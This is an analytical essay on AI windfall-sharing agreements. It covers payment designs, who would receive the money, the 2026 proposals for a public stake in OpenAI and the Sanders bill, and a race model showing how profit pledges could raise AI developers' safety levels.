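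Cullen O'Keefe, the lead author of the 2020 report, answered that later feedback favoured "super-junior equity", shares that rank behind all others and are worth little when the firm signs. A trust would hold them from that day, so later investors would know about its claim and could allow for it in the price they paid. But after many funding rounds, dilution might leave the trust with a very small part of the firm. If the contract guaranteed it a fixed percentage instead, part of the return on every new investment would go to the trust, and the firm would again struggle to fund the data centre.

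Shares have a clear advantage over cash when a firm tries to reduce what it owes. Cash payments depend on reported profit, which a signatory can lower by raising salaries or, as O'Keefe and colleagues warn, by making unnecessary capital expenditures. A distributor that holds ordinary shares is harder to cheat, because most tricks that hurt it would also hurt the other shareholders. It is less protected if the firm's controlling owners can move assets to another of their companies.

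### Options, convertible bonds, caps and market value

Several other arrangements would give the distributor a claim on a firm's success without giving it much at the start. One is an option, the right to buy shares later at a price set today. Suppose the distributor may buy 1% of a firm at a price that values the whole firm at $5 trillion. It gains nothing if the firm never exceeds that value, and about $50 billion if the firm reaches $10 trillion. New investors give up part of their gains only if the firm's value passes $5 trillion. The firm could reduce the option's value by paying large dividends before the distributor used it, since dividends lower the share price and go only to shareholders. To prevent this, the contract would have to lower the purchase price after each dividend.

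Contingent convertible bonds are loans that turn into shares when a specified event occurs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm could grant such bonds to a nonprofit, which could convert them only once the firm earned windfall profits. New investors could see in advance how many shares the conversion might create. But a single trigger, unlike brackets, would impose a large loss on existing owners at one threshold. If the nonprofit received 10% of the firm when profits reached 1% of GWP, the existing owners would lose about a tenth of all future profits, so they might delay revenue or spend more to stay below that level. Converting the bonds in small steps would weaken this incentive.

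If the conversion gave one holder a controlling stake, Delaware law could require the board to seek the best available price for it, as in a sale of the company. O'Keefe and colleagues would avoid this by issuing a minority stake or non-voting shares.

A profit cap limits what each share can earn over its lifetime and sends the rest to the distributor. OpenAI once had such a cap, which limited its first investors to 100 times what they put in. New investors know the most they can make, and the firm can set a different cap for each funding round. But once a share has reached its cap, its owner has no financial reason to want the firm to earn more.

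The cap also has to cover every way money reaches shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one that counts dividends, but many companies return much more by buying back shares. In the quarter to July, Nvidia spent $19.7 billion on buybacks and $6.0 billion on dividends, so a cap on dividends alone would have missed about three quarters of the money.

O'Keefe and colleagues find a trigger based on market value "especially promising", because managers can't easily push the share price down without angering shareholders. Such a trigger also responds early, since the share price reflects expected profits. This hurts new investors if the firm must pay in cash while it is still losing money, as both OpenAI and Anthropic were in the third quarter. Payment in shares would solve that problem. A firm could still lower its market value by returning cash to shareholders or splitting itself up, and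 one that stayed private would have no daily share price. Share prices can also soar and collapse within months, so the contract should use an average over a year or more.

### Whether the charge would discourage investment

Larks's more basic objection applies to any charge on corporate profit. The economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd showed that in a standard model of growth, the best long-run tax on capital is zero. A tax on the returns from investment makes people invest less every year, so workers eventually have less equipment to work with and earn lower wages. Society would do better to tax what individuals earn or spend. Larks says the usual reply relies on giving less weight to the distant future, which is awkward for supporters of the Clause who care about it most.

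Larks illustrates the damage with a project that returns 20% before tax. After corporate tax of 25% and a Clause payment of 50%, investors are left with a return of only 5%, and the firm would almost certainly abandon the project. However, the 50% rate applies only to profits above 10% of GWP, or $12.8 trillion a year. In the bracket where the Clause rate is 20%, the same investors would keep a return of 11%, compared with 15% without the Clause.

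A smaller loss remains. O'Keefe and colleagues put the cost of capital for internet software firms at about 10%, roughly the return that investors require. A project has to earn 13.3% before tax to leave them that much under corporate tax alone, and 18.2% in the 20% bracket. A signatory in that bracket would therefore give up every project that earns between those two rates. A rival that hasn't signed might take on some of these projects, but the world would then lose the payments on them.

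In response to the concern about innovation, O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a charge on windfall profits should barely affect firms' decisions now, because a windfall is so unlikely that it makes up little of a firm's current value. If one did arrive, they argued, the gains from AI would already be so large that sharing them would matter more than adding to them. They also argued that the public deserves a return on the basic research and education it has paid for, and that firms would sign only if they expected to benefit.

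Larks was unpersuaded, arguing that a firm might sign while the expected cost was small and then find its incentives much weaker once a windfall was close, or that a chief executive might sign for the good publicity at the firm's expense. The timing objection is strong, because the Clause would constrain a successful firm most just when it had the most money to invest.

They also disagreed about whether less innovation would be bad. The 2020 report had argued that AI development may harm outsiders, and that the Clause would make firms pay for some of that harm. Larks objected that profit is not itself a harm, and that specific harms call for specific charges, such as a carbon tax. O'Keefe agreed that targeted charges would be better, but compared the Clause to a petrol tax that pays for roads. Drivers who buy more fuel generally cause more wear, even though the tax doesn't measure the wear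 from each car. He also accepted that the report had not adequately addressed the case against taxing capital and that the Clause would discourage some innovation, though he thought the benefits probably outweighed this.

A different function could avoid much of the harm. As Korinek and Lockwood argue about taxes, a charge that falls only on economic rent does not deter investment. The function could approximate such a charge by letting signatories deduct the full cost of an investment in the year they make it. In the data centre example, the firm would deduct $10 billion and owe $2 billion less that year, so the centre would cost it a net $8 billion. It would then keep $0.96 billion a year, a 12% return, which is the same as it would have earned without the charge.

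This deduction would make it much easier to postpone payment. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP that spent half of them on new data centres would count as earning only 1%, and its bill for the year would fall from $268 billion to about $12 billion. The distributor would recover some of the difference from the centres' later profits, unless the firm reinvested those as well.

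## Choosing who receives the money: a charity, a global trust or a government

Usually only the parties to a contract can sue when someone breaks it. If a signatory refuses to pay, the recipient that distributes the money has to bring the claim. The choice of recipient therefore determines who may have to sue one of the world's richest companies.

Enforcing the contract and spending the money well call for different strengths. A charity might be excellent at choosing malaria programmes but reluctant to sue, particularly if most of its budget came from the firm it had to sue. A government has lawyers and tax inspectors, but it usually spends money on its own citizens.

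O'Keefe and colleagues say a distributor needs to do a lot of good per dollar, guard against managers who favour narrow interests, give the people it serves some voice, and be acceptable to the firms. They do not list the ability to collect a debt, and making the distributor acceptable to firms can weaken that ability. For example, they suggest winning firms over by giving them some influence over how the distributor spends the money, but a distributor under a firm's influence is less likely to sue that firm.

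### Three designs from 2020

The 2020 report ends by sketching three possible distributors. One of them, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, would work like a large charitable foundation. Experts in fields such as public health and economics would make grants to the projects that improved welfare most per dollar. Much of the money would probably go to poor countries, where O'Keefe and colleagues say the most effective opportunities are concentrated. Several managers would have to approve each grant, and no manager could approve one that mainly benefited their own country. A cap on grant size would limit the damage if a government corrupted someone at the fund.

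Nobody would have elected these experts, and people in richer countries might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the fund could guarantee every country a set amount each year, which would make it more acceptable but less effective.

In the United States, usually only a state attorney general could sue the fund for misusing the money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a remedy from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a nonprofit's charter should give an outside party, the "contract plaintiff", the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they neglect its purpose. Drafters could extend this right to let the contract plaintiff sue managers who fail to pursue a signatory's unpaid debts, for example because they have grown too friendly with that signatory.

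The second design is a trust with every living person, or perhaps every adult, as an equal beneficiary. Equal shares are easier to defend than the choices of a panel of experts, and the trustees would have a legal duty to act in the beneficiaries' interest. But one person's share would rarely be worth a lawsuit, so the trust would probably also need plaintiffs who could sue under the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues did not settle how to administer a trust for billions of people, or whether it would count as a charity, which affects the tax deduction signatories could claim.

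A government might try to seize the trust's money. O'Keefe and colleagues would base the trust in a country where this is unlikely, or set up several trusts in different countries and divert payments away from any that a government had captured. Someone other than the signatory would have to decide when to divert payments, because the signatory could otherwise do so to punish a trust that sued it.

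The AI for Good Fund is the closest of the designs to an international body. It would pay specialist teams, in fields such as health and infrastructure, to use AI in pursuit of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its board could include national governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. Some of these members, particularly any AI firm that had itself signed the contract, would have good reasons not to sue a signatory.

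Firms could also deduct services they donated to the teams, if the teams had asked for them. A firm that deducted the full sale price could settle a debt of $100,000 with a service that cost it $60,000 to run.

A body created by treaty would have a better claim to represent the world than a private fund, and it could also do work that needs governments. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from the University of Oxford, combines the redistribution of economic gains with technology transfer and limits on the spread of dangerous capabilities, and no charity could impose those limits. But governments would have to agree on a treaty, and much of the appeal of a contract is that it avoids the need for such agreement.

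| Recipient | Legitimacy | Reach | Independence | Ability to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Weak, because unelected experts choose | Any country, probably the poorest first | Good, if signatories have no say in appointments and it has other income | Can sue, but may lack the money or the will |
| Global trust | Better, because everyone has an equal share | Everyone it can identify and pay | Depends on the host country | Can sue, and its beneficiaries can press it to |
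| International body | Strong, if most governments take part | Member countries | Members may protect their own firms | Can sue, and can ask members for help |
| National government | Strong at home, weak abroad | Its own residents | Bargains with the same firms on other matters | Strongest, since it can also use taxes, licences and new laws |

A government would be a strong enforcer, but a president who wanted a developer's help with something else could offer to waive a payment, and residents of other countries would have no say. A charity's lack of money for enforcement is easier to fix. The contract could require each signatory to pay into a legal reserve when it signs, and the distributor could add to that reserve from the small early payments. At Nvidia's current profits, its payment under the sample function would be more than $1 billion a year, enough to fund a large legal team.

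### The Windfall Trust as it exists today

An organisation called the Windfall Trust now exists, but it does not yet do what the 2020 sketch describes. It began at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The institute's page *The Windfall Trust* describes plans for a fund in which everyone on Earth would own a share. The fund would pay the most economically vulnerable people first and eventually provide an income floor for everybody. In late 2024, the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit.

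In *The Missing Institution*, Yelizarova, one of the Trust's founding researchers, considers a claim on shares harder to evade than a pledge of profits, but warns that a public body would have to acquire the shares early and guess which companies will gain from AI.

She also compares two existing funds. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue, but they have no formal ownership and the state can cut the payment when its budget is short. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. Children's shares stay in trust until adulthood. A global fund would need protection at least as strong as the tribe's, since most of its beneficiaries could not vote in the country where it kept its money.

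People who are given shares can also sell them too easily. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia handed out vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became oligarchs. Yelizarova partly blames a lack of public education, and notes that Czechoslovakia did better with a large information campaign and a more stable economy. A global trust could avoid this problem by making its shares impossible to sell.

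The Windfall Trust now mainly advises others. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of the trust's chief executive, describes it as a "nonprofit policy accelerator" that helps governments and communities prepare for the economic effects of AI. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents its catalogue of policy ideas. Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes the two organisations' survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries about the economic future they want from AI. That is an average of about 16 people per country, which falls far short of giving the world's population a say in a fund. A developer that wanted to sign an agreement now would have to choose an existing charity or a government, or wait for someone to build the global trust.

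### The 2026 talks on public stakes in American developers

The US government has come closer than any global body to receiving shares in a frontier developer. OpenAI set out the general idea on 6 April 2026 in a paper that Goldman (2026) describes. It proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to The Decoder, the fund would hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider economy. OpenAI focused mostly on the United States but wrote that the solutions "must ultimately be global".

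OpenAI's page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this proposal as tentative, calling its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing copy presented as policy. The idea was not new to Sam Altman. Yelizarova notes that in 2021 he proposed requiring large corporations to give shares to a fund for US citizens.

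Press reports are the main source for what followed. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 June that Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to officials for months. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* relayed a CNBC report that the talks had lasted more than a year without producing terms.

President Trump confirmed on 5 June that his administration was discussing the idea. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026), he described an arrangement in which the American public "essentially becomes a partner" with the companies, and predicted that people would like AI better if they gained from it. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded.

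Tech Times also reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". The company does not seem to oppose public funds in principle, since *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a summary of a Senate bill, quotes an Anthropic proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". A firm can consistently support such funds and decline to give away its own shares.

Citing two people familiar with the talks, the *Financial Times* reported in early July that Altman had a plan for leading US developers to give 5% of their equity. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the story, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The government would pay no cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). The $42.6 billion figure assumes OpenAI's March valuation of $852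 billion. A source told Axios that the conversations were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Axios also reported that the shares might go into Trump accounts, which are investment accounts for American children.

Altman, who supposedly made the 5% offer, then said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies" in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered on 9 July. The evidence for the offer comes from anonymous sources. In early December 2026, there was still no public sign of a deal.

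The government would also need a legal way to take the shares. In June, Stan (2026) wrote in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that none existed, even though the administration already held stakes in Intel and IBM. Better Than Random's *Wind of change* explains that the government got its 10% stake in Intel in August 2025 by converting $8.9 billion in unpaid grants. It needed no new law and took no board seats or votes. That method would not fit an outright gift of shares.

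### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders wants to take ten times as much by law. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June 2026 as Senate bill 4825, would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the equity of large AI companies, payable in shares. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion.

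The tax would cover companies with at least $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would reach many suppliers that an agreement among developers would miss. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, and the public would receive half of the AI business. Customers that bought more than $25 million of AI products or services would have to report the purchase to the tax authority, which would make sales harder to hide. A company could not escape the tax by moving its legal home abroad if it kept the same managers or most of the same shareholders.

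A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate its members from a list drawn up by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could hold more than four seats. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and others to people who represent labour, privacy and public safety. Each year, the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing.

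The threshold has the same flaw as a payment schedule without brackets. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but with a little more revenue its owners would lose half the company. Such a firm might turn customers away or sell itself to a larger one. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* also argues that the bill would probably cover far more than the industry's leading firms.

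Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. BillTrack50's page, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), shows that the bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it and lists no later progress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. Such a law could also face a constitutional challenge. O'Keefe and colleagues warned in 2020 that a US court might treat a government's acquisition of AI shares as a taking that requires fair compensation.

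### What each person would get

If OpenAI gave the fund 5% of its equity at the March valuation, the fund would hold $42.6 billion. At the 5% annual payout rate in Sanders's bill, it would pay out $2.13 billion a year, which is $6.20 for each of about 343 million US residents or 26 cents for each of 8.2 billion people worldwide.

The table compares this with larger funds at the same payout rate. Sanders's estimate of $7 trillion for half of the companies implies a total value of $14 trillion.

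| What the fund holds | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per US resident | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.13 billion | $6.20 | $0.26 |
| 5% of OpenAI at $10 trillion | $500 billion | $25 billion | $73 | $3 |
| 5% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 | $4 |
| 50% of all companies under the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $43 |

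Alaska's dividend was $1,000 per person in 2025, according to the findings in the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. To pay every US resident that much from a 5% stake, the companies in the fund would need to be worth about $137 trillion, more than the world's annual output. A stake of the reported size would give Americans a modest bonus unless AI companies became many times more valuable.

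The fund could make even these payments only if it could turn shares into cash. OpenAI is losing money, so a fund that held its shares would probably have to sell some every year to pay anything. If the share price stayed flat and the company paid no dividends, the fund would have sold about half of its holding after 14 years. The fund could wait until OpenAI was profitable, but people who lost their jobs before then would get no help from it.

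A global fund could give each person more by paying fewer people. Yelizarova suggests starting with the poorest communities. The $35 billion payout in the third row would give 100 million people $350 each, about a third of the annual income of someone who lives on $3 a day.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government that holds shares in a developer loses money whenever its rules make the developer less valuable. Axios raised this problem about decisions on whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Washington has already made one such decision. Tom's Hardware noted that it delayed the company's GPT-5.6 days before news of the 5% offer. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by a tenth, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper.

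One reply is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate. Federal corporate tax takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit, and a 5% stake would add 5% of the remaining 79 cents, or about 4 cents. Governments also tax cigarettes heavily and still restrict their sale. If taking 21 cents has not stopped governments from regulating, taking 25 cents probably wouldn't either. The Sanders bill would raise the government's share to about 60 cents, a much bigger change.

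But this comparison leaves out two differences. A loss-making firm pays almost no corporate tax, but its shares can lose value the same day a regulator acts. A tax also applies to every company, whereas a government that owned part of OpenAI would have a reason to favour it over Anthropic. If every leading developer gave 5%, as Altman reportedly wants, the government would have less reason to prefer one of them, but it would still gain from rules that kept out newcomers or open-weight models. A fund that owned shares in all the leading developers would also lose from a price war between them. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that large, actively managed stakes in competing firms could attract antitrust scrutiny.

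Sanders treats public influence as a benefit because his commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. American Action Forum replies that putting the government in the boardroom creates perverse incentives. Shares without votes, like the government's stake in Intel, would keep officials out of management, but the government would still have a financial interest in the company. A broad fund, such as the one in OpenAI's April paper, would weaken that interest. If the fund also owned shares in the hospitals, banks and factories that buy AI, it would lose less if competition made AI cheaper.

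### Whether a gift would buy favours

A firm that volunteers its shares may expect something in return. Sebastian Mallaby, a host of CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, raises the theory that Altman is trying to win the government over. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026) adds that a company with the public as a shareholder is "harder to tax punitively".

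Giving away 5% of the shares costs the other owners 5% of all future after-tax profits. Raising the corporate tax rate from 21% to 25% would cost them about the same, because they would keep 75 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79. If the gift prevented a permanent tax rise of that size, it would pay for itself, and the public would gain nothing overall.

None of this proves that OpenAI wants favours, and companies that give nothing away lobby too. A contract can also make the gift harder to use as leverage. If the firm hands over all the shares at once and can't take them back, it has nothing left to withhold when the government later regulates it strictly. Yearly donations at the firm's discretion would give it much more leverage. Publishing the terms and offering the same ones to every developer would also help. The benefits a government can legitimately offer in exchange are a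 separate part of the bargain.

### People outside the home country

A US fund would leave out about 96% of the world's population, including many people in the countries most exposed to disruption from AI. Yelizarova argues that these countries often lack the tax base to cushion job losses and the influence to demand a share. She cites a forecast by the consulting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, with only $1.7 trillion going to the Global South outside China. Some of the money could also go to needs that cross borders. The Environmental Change Institute at Oxford reports that its researcher Francesco Fuso Nerini has proposed directing part of the wealth from AI towards global priorities such as climate change.

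Supporters of a national fund can answer that the US government could hold the shares now, while the global trust is still a plan. American voters can also remove officials who misuse the fund. And a national fund does not rule out a global one, since a firm that gives 5% of its shares to the US government could still give some of the other 95% to a global trust.

The last of these replies is weaker than it looks, because a firm that had already satisfied its own government would have less to gain from a second gift, and the government would have a reason to oppose one. With a 5% stake, the government would bear 5 cents of every dollar the firm paid to a global distributor, compared with 50 cents under the Sanders bill. It would also have a reason to oppose other countries' taxes on the firm, so a large national stake could make a multilateral tax harder to negotiate.

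Settling both shares in one agreement would be safer. If a developer gave 5% of its equity, four fifths could go to its home government and one fifth to a global trust. Each recipient could sue for its own part but could not waive the other's. On the figures above, Americans would still get about $5 each. The trust would get $426 million a year, or 5 cents for each person in the world, so it would do better to spend the money on a few million of the poorest. A firm that tried to have the agreement declared invalid would face its own government in court as well as the trust.

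## Getting firms to sign

Windfall agreements are voluntary, so a firm will sign only if it expects to be better off than if it refused. A developer's outside option, meaning what it gets if the talks fail, is to keep its windfall, minus whatever governments later tax or seize, and to live with how customers, staff and voters judge it for refusing to share.

Let C be the present value of the payments a firm expects to make, G the value of the goodwill it earns by signing, and R the amount by which signing reduces its expected losses to later taxes or seizure. The firm signs if

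C < G + R.

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a firm earns $5 trillion a year and pays $488 billion, or 9.8% of its profits. Suppose it also fears a levy that would take half of those profits. If signing lowers the chance of the levy by 20 percentage points, it saves the firm 10% of its profits on average, which is more than the payment even without any goodwill. If signing lowers the chance by only 15 points, it saves 7.5%, and goodwill has to make up the other 2.3%.

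A charity has little bargaining power on its own because it cannot impose a tax. Its offer is attractive to firms only if governments might do something worse to them, which depends on whether governments could agree on a tax and collect it.

### What a firm gains

Some of the gains, such as easier hiring, begin as soon as a firm signs, decades before it might owe anything. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. The effect of a single pledge would surely be much smaller, since firms with good reputations differ from others in many ways. But AI researchers are scarce and expensive. A developer with a $3 billion payroll would save $150 million a year if signing let it pay 5% less.

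This advantage would disappear if every developer made the same pledge, because the pledge would give researchers no reason to prefer one developer over another. The whole industry might still become more popular with voters.

Signing could also reduce a firm's political risk. Governments may be slower to tax or seize a firm that has already promised to share its profits, and people who expect payments would have a reason to defend it. The protection could be greatest abroad, because a country that seized the local assets of a firm with worldwide obligations would anger other countries that hoped to benefit.

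One precedent for a firm offering to share its profits is Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. It feared criticism and nationalisation, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

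Signing a windfall agreement might draw political scrutiny to a firm, because critics could take the signature to mean that the firm expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that signing should suggest the opposite. Managers have duties to shareholders, so a firm should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn a windfall. This answers the critics but is a problem for the proposal, because the easiest firms to recruit would be the ones least likely to owe anything.

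### What governments can offer or withhold

Faster permits may be the most valuable thing a government has to offer. In the earlier example, a data centre costs $10 billion and earns $4 billion a year. If it runs indefinitely, it is worth $30 billion more than it costs, at a discount rate of 10%. Opening it a year late would reduce that gain by about $2.7 billion, a loss the government could spare the firm by approving the project a year sooner.

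US law limits what a government can demand in exchange for a permit. In Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District (2013), the Supreme Court held that an authority demanding money for a land-use permit must show that the demand is roughly proportional to the project's effects. A share of worldwide profits would be hard to justify as compensation for a data centre's use of water and power. A government would face less legal risk if it offered a faster procedure to firms that chose to sign and gave everyone else a fair hearing.

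Governments also buy AI services, and could favor signatories when they do. A firm would give up no more for this preference than the profit it expected from the government contracts. The government might end up with a worse supplier.

A country could go further and let only signatories sell AI services there. Its leverage depends on how much a developer earns there. If a developer makes $2 billion a year in a country, it would rather leave than accept terms that cost it $3 billion a year, unless it feared that other countries would copy them. A group of countries that together provide a third of the developer's profits could ask for much more than any of them could alone.

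A country's threat to exclude a developer that won't sign is more believable if the country can buy AI elsewhere. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by a few months, so a country that excluded a closed developer would lose only the difference between the two. If open models fell years behind, few governments would be willing to cut their own businesses off from the closed ones.

Only governments can offer these inducements, so the contract approach depends on government help more than its supporters might like. But a few countries could provide that help separately, whereas a multilateral tax requires many to agree on the same rules.

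### How the price rises as a windfall approaches

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise would have cost a firm $649 million in 2019. They assume a 1% chance that the firm owes $488 billion a year from 2060 on and a 99% chance that it never owes anything. To convert future payments into a present cost, they multiply by 0.9 for each year of delay. The 2060 payment is 41 years away, so it counts for 0.9⁴¹, or 1.3%, of its face value. The discounted payments total $64.9 billion, and 1% of that is $649 million.

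*The Windfall Clause* compares the promise's $649 million cost with the $447 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year. After adjusting for inflation, the promise costs about 60% more. This comparison overstates the Clause's relative cost, because the $649 million covers all future years and Gilead's gift covers only one.

But the estimate is somewhat too low. Standard discounting at 10% divides by 1.1 each year instead of multiplying by 0.9, which raises the cost to about $1.1 billion. The payments are also in constant 2010 dollars, while a published cost of capital usually includes inflation. If 2 points of the 10% are inflation, the right rate is about 8% and the promise costs $2.8 billion, which would still be small for a large technology company.

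The cost depends far more on the firm's prospects. In the table, the payment stays at $488 billion a year, and only its probability and starting date change.

| Chance of owing the payments | Years until the first payment | Cost by the 2020 method | Cost by standard discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 | $0.65 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 5% | 20 | $30 billion | $40 billion |
| 20% | 10 | $340 billion | $414 billion |

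The cost calculated by the 2020 method rises about 524-fold from the first row to the last. The higher probability multiplies the cost by 20, and the earlier start multiplies it by about 26.

The promise costs the same 9.8% of the expected windfall in every row, but the windfall matters more to some firms than to others. Once investors value a firm mainly for its windfall, the promise costs them almost a tenth of the company. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026. If all of that value had rested on a windfall of this size, the promise would have cost its owners about $83 billion, ignoring taxes, or roughly twice the value of the 5% stake that Altman reportedly offered the US government.

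The value of goodwill does not grow at the same rate. Suppose again that signing lowers the chance of a 50% levy by 15 points. In the first row, this saves the firm $500 million, so goodwill has to be worth only another $150 million, or one year of the pay savings described above. In the last row, it saves $261 billion, which leaves a gap of $79 billion that no plausible improvement in hiring or publicity would fill. Good publicity might therefore persuade a firm whose windfall is remote, but a firm close to a windfall will sign only if it has a lot to fear from refusing.

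O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm with a higher chance of a windfall might accept a smaller obligation. But an obligation small enough to fully offset that higher chance would leave almost nothing to distribute. To bring the cost in the last row down to $649 million, the distributor would have to cut the payment from $488 billion a year to less than $1 billion.

A promise that costs a firm little may still be worth a lot to others, partly because people may worry less about AI if they know the promise exists, even if no firm ever owes anything. The public also has less reason than shareholders to discount the distant future at 10% a year. If extreme inequality would last for centuries, it would do about as much harm whether it began in ten years or in forty.

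### When a race gives firms a reason to sign

Signing might also make competition safer for the firms themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this possibility by adding a pledge to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model of an AI race.

In the original model, several firms compete to be first to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Each has a capability, which sets how fast it can work, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would leave every firm with nothing.

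A firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins without one, where e is the firm's enmity towards the rival. A firm with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a firm with e = 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose e is 0.5 and the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by 0.2, which both firms know. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Its expected payoff would be almost 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it lost. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety until the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking it. This happens at 0.4, where the runner-up gets 0.2 either way and the chance of disaster is 60%. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

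Bova and colleagues then let the firms pledge that the winner will give away a share τ of the prize. A second number, d, measures how much the firms dislike the way the distributor spends the money. At d = 0, a donated dollar is worth as much to a firm as a dollar it keeps. At d = 1, a donated dollar is worth nothing to it. The pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

If the firms pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.28. The runner-up now loses less by coming second, since half the prize will go to causes it mostly likes. The leader can raise its safety to 0.72 without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65, even though it gives away half its winnings, and the runner-up's rises from 0.2 to 0.47. A pledge of 65% would make this race completely safe.

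Firms can join early, before anyone knows who leads, or late, when everyone knows. The table applies the model's equations to the paper's main example, where e is 0.5 and each firm's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. The third column gives the largest d at which firms would agree, before the race, to pledge the entire prize. The last column gives the chance, if d is 0.4, that the leader would later prefer no agreement.

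| Number of firms | Chance of disaster without an agreement | Largest d at which firms pledge everything | Chance that the leader later wants to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 0.42 | 72% |
| 4 | 39% | 0.62 | 52% |
| 9 | 62% | 0.79 | 23% |

More competitors make the race more dangerous, so each firm gains more from a pledge that reduces the danger. With four firms, the limit on d is higher than e, so the firms could dislike the distributor's spending more than a rival's victory and still sign.

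The last column is less encouraging. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms rarely have a reason to withdraw once they learn who is ahead, but this does not follow from their equations. A leader with a lead of at least 0.5 is completely safe without the pledge, which costs it money for nothing in return. With two firms, this happens in 56% of races. In another 16%, the leader would accept a smaller pledge but would rather have no agreement than give away the whole prize. Bova and colleagues reach their conclusion by asking whether some agreement would suit a typical leader, which is a weaker test than whether the leader would keep the agreement it had signed. The runner-up in this example always wants the agreement to continue. An early pledge is therefore useful only if the leader cannot easily leave.

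The case for signing also depends heavily on d. A firm that cares only about its own profit has a d of 1, so the fraction above equals 1 whatever the firms pledge. Enmity stays the same, the race is no safer, and the winner loses part of its prize. The model thus applies to developers whose leaders value what the distributor would fund. This is a reason to let firms help choose the causes when they sign, but not to let them control the spending afterwards.

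The size of the pledge also matters. The sample windfall function takes about 10% of a $5 trillion profit. With τ at 0.1 and d at 0.2, safety in the two-firm race rises only from 0.40 to 0.44. Larger improvements require firms to give away most of the prize, which would be much harder to negotiate.

The model also assumes that one firm takes the whole prize, that a disaster hurts all firms equally and that a firm can become safer only by slowing down. Today several developers share the market, and a firm can sometimes sell more by being safer. Bova and colleagues mention races with several winners as a subject for further work. Their model shows that signing can serve a firm's interests under some conditions, but not whether today's developers meet them.

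### How concentration cuts both ways

Getting a few firms to agree is easier than getting many to. If each firm independently has an 80% chance of signing, the chance that all sign is 80% with one firm, 41% with four and 13% with nine. A small group can also settle the details in one room, and each firm can see whether the others are keeping their word.

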